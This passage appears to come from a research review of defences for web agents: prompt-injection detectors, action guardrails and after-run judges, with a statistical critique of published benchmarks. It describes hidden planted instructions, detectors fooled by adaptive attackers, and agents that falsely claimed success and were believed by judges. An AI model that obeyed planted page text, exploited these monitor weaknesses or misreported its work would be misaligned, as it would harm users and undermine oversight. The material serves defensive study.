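| SnapGuard | Screenshot | Link destinations and text that exists only in the code |
| WAInjectBench's text classifier | Text | Changes to images |
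| WAInjectBench's image classifier | Images | Text that exists only in the code |
| WARD | Screenshot, HTML and the user's task | Content outside the current page |

A detector can still miss an attack when it has the right input. WAInjectBench found that some detectors could identify explicit instructions and visible changes to images, but largely failed when the attack contained no explicit instruction or when the change was too slight to see. A text classifier may not flag a polite notice that looks like part of the website, even though it receives every word.

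Attackers can also study a detector before they act. Zhang and colleagues found that defences for web agents, including ones that do well against fixed attacks, largely failed against attackers who adapted to them. A detector's score on a fixed set of attacks is therefore likely to overstate how well it will work in practice.

### Detectors that react to the wrong thing

High scores can be misleading for another reason. Li, Fan and Zhuang (*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, 2026) tested a detector that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a page. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, with recorded tasks from real websites. They planted instructions in a banner on the screenshot or in a node of the accessibility tree, then trained a simple classifier to recognise the affected steps.

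The classifier's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen planted step higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.0. The classifier's AUC was 0.998 on banners and 0.705 on text in the tree. Taken at face value, these numbers suggest that attacks are much easier to detect in images than in page text.

Li and colleagues replaced each malicious banner with a gibberish one of the same size, colour and position. The classifier couldn't reliably tell the two apart, so it may have learned to detect the presence of a banner rather than its wording. With only 20 pairs, the test doesn't rule out some sensitivity to the words.

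The tree results had a similar flaw. A formula using only the step number, the length of the task, the length of the prompt and the change in that length separated clean from planted steps perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. Every planted page was longer than its clean version, so a detector could succeed without using the page's content. In real use, a detector has no clean copy of the page for comparison.

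A detector that responds to banners would flag the library's cookie notice. SnapGuard's first signal could have the same weakness. Suppose 10% of a page's pixels lie on edges of equal strength G and the rest are flat. Then φ is 0.1 × 0.9 × G², or 0.09G². If a plain dialog covers half the page and leaves 5% of the pixels on edges, φ falls to 0.0475G², about half its earlier value, whether the dialog is malicious or a harmless sign-in prompt.

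Du and colleagues limit this problem by setting the threshold on harmless pages, so that at most a chosen share of them falls below it. The limit holds only for pages like those in their sample. A developer whose agent mainly visits sparse forms would have to set the threshold again.

Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a task. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless pages and the agent visits 20, the chance of at least one false alarm is

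1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

if the alarms are independent. To keep that chance below 10%, the detector could flag only about one harmless page in 200. And because most pages contain no attack, most alarms would be false. Among 10,000 pages with ten attacks, a detector that caught three quarters of the attacks and flagged 5% of the harmless pages would raise seven or eight real alarms and about 500 false ones. Users who see that many would soon learn to dismiss them.

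### Can a harness find hidden text by comparing code with appearance?

A harness that captures both the tree and the screenshot could look for text that appears in only one of them. It would extract the words from the screenshot with text-recognition software, match them to the tree, and mark any text left unmatched. BrowserGym's visibility figures would help, because they show which elements are outside the window. They wouldn't be enough, since an element can be inside the window and still show nothing a person can read.

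This should catch both Merj's misleading labels and the text that Gmail's readers couldn't see. It would miss visible reviews and pop-ups, because their words appear both in the code and on screen. It would also miss altered photographs, because the code contains no description of their pixels to check against.

False alarms are likely to be the main obstacle. Well-built pages contain a lot of text that isn't on the screen, so a rule that flagged any hidden text would flag nearly all of them. The library's shop might have a label for its basket icon, descriptions of its photographs, a link that lets keyboard users skip the menu, and text that is visible only after scrolling down. Developers add much of this text for screen-reader users, so the most accessible sites might trigger the most alarms. The text-recognition software would add errors by misreading small or decorative lettering.

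A narrower rule could ignore short labels and anything that becomes visible when the agent scrolls, and flag only longer passages that address the reader. To test this rule, researchers would need to run it on thousands of ordinary pages and count the alarms. They would also need a control like the one Li and colleagues used, with harmless hidden text of the same length and in the same place as the planted text. Without it, a good score might show only that the rule can find hidden text.

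A harness could also use the comparison without raising an alarm. It could mark the text as "not visible on screen" and let the model decide how much weight to give it, or keep the names of controls and drop hidden paragraphs. After a mistake, the agent would then lose a piece of information instead of having its task stopped. That loss could still be serious, since in Enomoto and colleagues' second study a step often depended on only a single label or attribute.

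Comparing inputs won't reveal content planted in visible text that a user has asked the agent to read, because the code and the screen contain the same text. A guardrail has to check the agent's proposed next action instead.

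## Which inputs help a monitor recognise an unsafe action?

Suppose the library's application form has three pages, each with a "Continue" button. The first two buttons open the next page, but the third sends the application and emails the two referees Ana Reyes has named. A guardrail, which reviews each action before the harness executes it, should allow the first two clicks and ask for the user's approval of the third. It can't distinguish them by the button's name, role or colour, because these are the same on every page.

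To judge the click, a reviewer has to know where it leads, what data it will send, how much money it will spend, whether anyone can undo it and who else it affects. Each form of the page carries only some of these facts:

| Fact about the click | DOM text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Present for links and ordinary forms; often absent when a script handles the click | Only if the harness adds it | Absent |
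| Data to be sent | Hidden fields, but not always what the agent has typed | Contents of visible fields | Contents of fields in the window, with passwords masked |
| Amount | If the page states it | If the page states it as text | If it is in the window |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Only if the page explains it | Only if the page explains it | Only if the page explains it, in the window |
| Who else it affects | Only if the page explains it | Only if the page explains it | Only if the page explains it, in the window |

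The effects in the last two rows are the hardest to recognise because they happen on the server. The server emails referees as soon as an application arrives, but no representation of the page shows this unless the library has put a sentence about it near the button.

A harness can get some of the missing facts by looking at the request the browser is about to send. WebOperator checks the type of request only after the click, but the Chrome DevTools Protocol lets software hold a request until a reviewer has examined it. The held request contains the real destination and data, including hidden fields and anything a script has added. It still doesn't show what the server will do. For example, a request that saves a draft application can look almost the same as one that submits it.

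### Judging a single click

*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge the risk of actions from different forms of a page. The dataset contains 4,939 actions from 193 real websites, and trained annotators labelled each one as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Safe actions have trivial effects that the user can undo at once, such as typing a review without posting it. Low-risk actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a basket. High-risk actions may be irreversible, cost money or affect other people, such as sending an email. By these definitions, the library's first two "Continue" buttons are safe and the third is high-risk.

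The annotators spent up to an hour searching each website for actions that change something. When they couldn't tell how risky an action was, they could carry it out and then correct the label. The models had to predict the label without trying the action, so some correct answers may depend on facts that were in neither the page's text nor its screenshot.

Each model judged actions from either the accessibility tree or a screenshot with a box around the target. It always received the page's address, the target's HTML tag and a description of the target as text as well. A model with a screenshot could identify a button without reading its label in the image. The experiment mainly compares what the tree and the screenshot add to that text.

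Zheng and colleagues divided the test actions into four sets, according to how much they differed from the data they later used for training. These are the average accuracies of seven untrained models. For two of the seven, the comparison is between a text model and a vision model from the same family:

| Test set | Actions | Tree | Screenshot | Better with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-visited websites | 143 | 52.4% | 44.9% | 6 of 7 |
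| Social and entertainment websites | 1,669 | 62.4% | 53.9% | 7 of 7 |
| New websites of familiar kinds | 650 | 42.8% | 52.3% | 0 of 7 |
| New actions on familiar websites | 495 | 55.6% | 53.3% | 5 of 7 |

Untrained models did better with text in 18 of the 28 comparisons, though the paper concludes that they did so "consistently". On new websites of familiar kinds, every model did better with the screenshot, by 2.0 to 16.7 points.

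Zheng and colleagues don't explain this exception. Perhaps bad markup on those websites produced unusually poor accessibility trees. GPT-4o's accuracy with the tree fell from 69.2% on social and entertainment websites to 39.2% on this set, while its accuracy with screenshots fell only from 60.6% to 50.2%. If bad markup is the reason, the better input for a monitor depends on the website, as it does for an agent.

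Accuracy also gives harmless and dangerous mistakes the same weight. With screenshots, GPT-4o mini found 78.2% of the high-risk actions on familiar websites, far more than GPT-4o, but correctly labelled only 6.5% of the low-risk ones, probably because it called many of them high-risk. A guardrail like that would catch many dangerous clicks, but it would also keep interrupting the user over harmless actions, such as changing a shopping basket or a language setting.

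When Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the accessibility tree, extended thinking improved its accuracy on three of the four sets but reduced the share of high-risk actions it found, also on three of the four. All these models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a current model would do. Newer models are much better at reading screenshots, so the comparison between inputs may also be out of date.

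### What training changed

Zheng and colleagues then trained small open models on 1,982 labelled actions. They used Qwen2.5-7B for the accessibility tree and its vision counterpart, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for screenshots:

| Test set | Accuracy, tree | Accuracy, screenshot | High-risk recall, tree | High-risk recall, screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-visited websites | 68.5% | 84.6% | 88.0% | 86.0% |
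| Social and entertainment websites | 67.8% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 66.8% |
| New websites of familiar kinds | 64.2% | 87.8% | 87.0% | 90.2% |
| New actions on familiar websites | 79.4% | 86.7% | 84.0% | 83.2% |
| Average of the four | 70.0% | 83.6% | 82.0% | 81.6% |

The screenshot model was much more accurate than the tree model on every set, but the two found almost exactly the same share of high-risk actions. Most of the screenshot model's advantage must therefore come from safe or low-risk actions. On new websites, for instance, it correctly labelled 87.4% of the low-risk actions, compared with 55.5% for the tree model.

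If a user wants the agent to stop only before high-risk actions, recall gives no reason to prefer screenshots. The screenshot model might still flag fewer harmless actions as high-risk, but accuracy and recall don't show how often either model did this. A comparison of false alarms would be more useful to someone choosing between the two.

The result also doesn't isolate the effect of the input. The vision model had been trained differently before Zheng and colleagues began their own training, so it may have been a better starting point. The annotators worked on the rendered pages, which perhaps made their labels easier to learn from screenshots.

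Both models missed about a third of the high-risk actions on social and entertainment websites, which they hadn't seen in training. Because this test set is by far the largest, recall falls from about 82% to about 76% for both models if every action counts equally. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% recall too low for payments and legal commitments, since one in 20 risky actions would still go through.

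Some of the remaining errors came from judging a button by its name. A model labelled a "Checkout" button high-risk, although the button only opened the next step of a booking. During an application for a US passport, a model overestimated the risk of ticking a box to acknowledge the privacy terms. Ticking the box was reversible and had no effect until the applicant pressed "Submit". Zheng and colleagues suggest that guardrails need a better understanding of how websites respond to actions. If the library's pages include a progress bar, a guardrail could at least use it to tell that a "Continue" button is on step three of three.

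### Looking for side effects after a run

A judge reviews a whole run after it has finished, when the consequences may be easier to see. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of such judges with those of six human experts. The researchers collected 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks and used 1,106 of them to test the judges. The experts marked whether each run had succeeded, whether the agent had repeated actions without making progress, and whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, such as buying several irrelevant products when the user wanted one.

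Each judge received the user's goal and a list of the agent's actions, with the reasoning the agent had given for them. It also received the final page of the run as a tree or a screenshot. For GPT-4o mini, the researchers tried both together and neither as well:

| Final page given to GPT-4o mini | Side effects found (recall) | Flags that were right (precision) | Runs flagged, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
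| Tree | 70.8% | 7.2% | 708 |
| Screenshot | 31.9% | 6.6% | 348 |
| Tree and screenshot | 31.9% | 6.5% | 354 |
| Neither | 76.4% | 7.2% | 764 |

It looks as if the tree more than doubled the judge's ability to find side effects. To check this, we need to know how many runs really had them. The paper gives percentages, but the number can be worked out. A recall of 70.8% is 51 out of 72, 31.9% is 23 out of 72, and 76.4% is 55 out of 72. The overall recall of every other judge also matches a whole number out of 72, as do the results for the separate benchmarks when added together. So there were almost certainly 72 real cases:

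72 ÷ 1,106 ≈ 6.5%

The base rate, the share of runs that had side effects, is 6.5%. A judge that flagged every run would have this precision, and one that flagged runs at random would match it on average. GPT-4o mini's precision of 7.2% with the tree is barely better.

Dividing the number of cases the judge found by its precision gives the number of runs it flagged. With the accessibility tree, that is 51 ÷ 0.072, or about 708 runs, which is 64% of the total. Picking 708 runs at random would have found about 46 of the 72 cases, and chance could easily account for the five more that the judge found. With the screenshot, the judge flagged about 31% of the runs and found 23 cases, about as many as random picks would have found.

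The tree judge therefore found more cases mainly because it flagged about twice as many runs. The judge that was given no page found slightly more still, for the same reason.

Stronger models showed no such gap between the two inputs:

| Judge | Recall, tree | Precision, tree | Recall, screenshot | Precision, screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 7.7% | 90.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.6% | 9.0% | 58.3% | 8.8% |
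| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.7% | 14.0% | 44.4% | 14.1% |

Claude was the most selective, with a precision about twice the base rate. It found seven more cases with the screenshot than with the accessibility tree. But even Claude was wrong about six of every seven runs it flagged, and it missed more than half of the real cases.

This experiment is a weak test of page inputs because the judges saw only the last page. If an agent orders the wrong photograph and then goes back to the library's home page, neither the tree nor the screenshot of the home page shows the order. The judge has to find the order in the list of actions, which was the same for every input. A fairer comparison would give the judge the page at every step, or at least before and after each action that changed something.

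The expert labels are uncertain too. Two annotators agreed on 89.3% of the runs they both checked, but that figure measures agreement on whether a run succeeded, which is easier to define than whether an action "could" have side effects. With 72 positive cases, disagreement over about two dozen runs would change every number in the tables.

### Why a good score can still mean many false alarms

The base rate affects action guardrails as much as it affects judges. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested newer models as guardrails on 324 actions from ordinary computer tasks. Each guardrail received the user's instruction, a screenshot and the accessibility tree, and labelled each action as allowed, unrelated to the user's request, or unsafe. The study therefore measures how well guardrails perform with both a screenshot and the tree, but doesn't compare the two inputs.

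Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, labelling 79.9% of the actions correctly. When it called an action unsafe, it was right 84% of the time. Its F1 score for unsafe actions was 0.76, which implies that it found about 69% of them.

But 128 of the 324 actions were unsafe, or about 40%, because the researchers wanted enough examples to test. Real agents presumably take far fewer unsafe actions. From the published figures, Gemini must have raised about 17 false alarms on the 196 other actions, a rate of about 8.7%. If only one action in 100 were unsafe and the two rates stayed the same, its precision would be

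0.69 × 0.01 ÷ (0.69 × 0.01 + 0.087 × 0.99) ≈ 0.07

So a guardrail that was right in 84% of its alarms on the benchmark would be right in about 7% of them in use.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Many of the harmless actions in the benchmark were deliberately odd, and Gemini made no mistakes on the 49 actions taken from ordinary runs. With so few examples, though, its false-alarm rate on ordinary actions could be as high as about 6%. If the rate were 1%, precision would be about 41%. A developer would have to run the guardrail on thousands of ordinary actions to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

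Some benchmarks contain even more dangerous tasks. For *BeSafe-Bench*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite ordinary WebArena tasks so that each could lead to a particular kind of harm, such as leaking private data, although the user asked for nothing malicious. They tested two web agents running on GPT-5, one of which, AWM, also kept a memory of procedures that had worked before. The agents triggered a risk in 75% and 70% of runs, and completed only 10% and 11% of the tasks safely.

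A monitor that flagged everything would therefore have a precision of 6.5% on Lù and colleagues' runs, about 22% for high-risk actions in *WebGuard*, 40% in *OSGuard* and at least 70% on *BeSafe-Bench*'s web tasks. Differences in precision across these studies would mostly reflect how the researchers chose their cases. Recall and the false-alarm rate are better for comparison, because a developer can combine them with an estimate of how common unsafe actions are in practice.

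*BeSafe-Bench* used GPT-5 to review the agents' runs rather than testing a live guardrail. The prompt named the expected risk, explained how an agent might trigger it and listed the agent's actions. A guardrail monitoring a real purchase has no such explanation. GPT-5 also wrote the tasks and powered the agents, so its blind spots could affect all three parts of the benchmark.

A monitor should check runs that seem to be failing as well as those that seem to be going well. In more than half of the runs (60% and 56%), the agent failed at its task and still triggered a risk. For example, an agent that couldn't finish Ana's application might still have sent her details to the wrong department.

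### Dangers that neither input shows

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also tested their best guardrail in full tasks. They took 40 OSWorld tasks that an agent could already complete and changed the environment to make 45 versions with a hidden danger. The user's instructions stayed the same, and the agent could always finish safely. In one task, the user wanted to delete all YouTube pages from the browser's history, and the researchers added two pages from other websites whose addresses contained the word "youtube". An agent that searched for the word and deleted every result would delete those pages too.

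Without a guardrail, the agent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) completed all 45 tasks, 28 of them safely and 17 with some harm. With Gemini as the guardrail, it still completed 28 safely, and unsafe completions fell only from 17 to 15. In the other two runs, the guardrail rejected the agent's proposals until the run stopped. Without the guardrail, the agent had completed one of those two tasks safely and the other unsafely.

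The guardrail prevented two of the 17 unsafe completions. It would have prevented about 12 if it had caught 69% of the dangers, as it did in the test of single actions. It had already labelled only about half of the single actions from tasks of this kind correctly. The researchers suggest that the circumstances that mislead an agent also tend to mislead a guardrail.

The agent and the guardrail were models from different companies, and the guardrail had an accessibility tree as well as a screenshot, but neither difference helped much. In some tasks, the important fact may not have been on the screen. In one, a user asked the agent to upload the changes in a software project, and the researchers had put a file of secret keys in the project's folder. If the agent types a command that uploads everything, the guardrail can't tell that the keys are included unless the terminal has listed the files.

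Most of these tasks take place in desktop programs, but websites have similar problems. The library's form might publish every applicant's name on a public list, or a "Save" button might overwrite an application that Ana started last week. To find out, the guardrail would need to look at another page or use a tool that reports the current data. Seeing more of the agent's current page wouldn't be enough.

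### Should the monitor read what the agent read?

The simplest arrangement is to give the monitor the same observation as the agent. If an agent that reads the accessibility tree proposes `click [36]`, the monitor needs that tree to identify element 36. The harness doesn't have to capture anything extra, and the two models can't produce conflicting results just because the page changed between two captures. The monitor can also check whether the agent's choice makes sense given the observation it received.

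The drawback of giving the monitor the same input as the agent is that errors in that input can mislead both. If a wrong ARIA label leads an agent to press "Submit" when it means to save a draft, a monitor that reads only the same accessibility tree has no evidence of the mistake.

With a screenshot, the monitor could spot the mistake. Suppose wrong labels lead the agent to propose a harmful click in 5% of tasks, and a monitor with its own view misses 18% of harmful clicks for unrelated reasons. Then

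0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009

or 0.9% of the tasks would end in a harmful click. If the monitor believes the same wrong labels, the figure could be as high as 5%. The benefit depends on the two models failing for different reasons, and the full-task results in *OSGuard* suggest that they often don't.

When an agent reads the tree, a screenshot gives the monitor an independent view and adds few tokens. Adding a tree to review a screenshot agent would take several times as many tokens, though the harness could send just the part around the target. The harness also has to link the two views, which it can do by drawing a box around the element the agent has chosen, as Zheng and colleagues did. If the element is outside the window, the harness has to scroll to it before taking the screenshot.

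A monitor that compares two views can also raise false alarms, since a button with the visible text "Continue" may correctly have the accessible name "Continue to step 2".

Another option is to give the monitor everything, including both forms of the page and the details of the request. In principle, this covers the most kinds of mistake, but it costs the most to run, and the extra input may distract the monitor. When GPT-4o mini judged whether runs had succeeded, Lù and colleagues found that its "successful" verdicts were correct 64.5% of the time with a screenshot and 62.1% of the time with both a screenshot and an accessibility tree. The difference is small and comes from a weak model, so it isn't a strong reason to withhold information from a current one.

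The evidence is better for keeping the agent's own account away from the monitor. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, a user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but claimed that it had, and the judge repeated the claim.

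Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan kept such explanations out of their test. They created some of the proposed actions by using a model to generate a new task and a step towards it. They gave the guardrail the user's original instruction and the proposed action, but not the new task. The guardrail had to classify whether the action fit the instruction.

An agent's reasoning can still help a monitor. If an agent writes that it is clicking a link because a review told it to, the monitor can recognise that the agent is no longer working for its user. One compromise is for the monitor to judge the action first without seeing the reasoning, then read the reasoning only to look for new grounds to stop the action. That way, a confident but mistaken explanation can't make the monitor drop an objection.

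The monitor also has to treat page text cautiously, because an attacker could plant a false statement that the user has already approved the purchase. A harness can lower this risk by sending the monitor only the user's request, the proposed action and a few facts about the target, such as its visible text and destination. But the monitor may then miss the sentence explaining that the order is final.

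### What a supervising user can't see

In Zheng and colleagues' design, the agent pauses when the guardrail flags an action as too risky. The user can then approve, reject or change the action. This works only if the user can tell what the agent is about to do, and most users will look at the page on the screen.

A user can fairly easily follow an agent that works from screenshots, but neither the user nor the agent can see where a button leads or what a hidden field contains.

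An agent that reads text can act on things the user never sees. A hidden paragraph might tell it to visit another website, and the user would see the page change for no apparent reason. The agent can also submit an application while a cookie banner hides the button from the user.

WebMCP tools even let the agent send Ana's application without opening the form. This can make the action easier to review, because the call lists the job number, name and email address that the agent is about to send. A user can check those three values more quickly than three pages of a form, provided the tool works as described.

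A request to approve a browser click could be equally specific. "Allow click on e12?" gives the user nothing to judge. The harness could show a picture of the page with the button marked, the button's visible and accessible names if they differ in meaning, the address it leads to, and the data the browser would send. If the agent is relying on text that isn't on the screen, the request could quote it. Ana could then notice that her application is about to go out with the wrong email address.

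Even clear requests become less useful if there are too many. If a guardrail raised false alarms at the rate Gemini did on *OSGuard*, which has an unusual mix of cases, it would needlessly interrupt a 20-step task between one and two times on average.

Users may also want to check a run afterwards. If the agent reads the accessibility tree, the log has to include the tree as well as screenshots. A button that appears as "Cancel" on screen may be labelled "Apply" in the tree, and a user who has only the screenshots can't tell why the agent clicked it.
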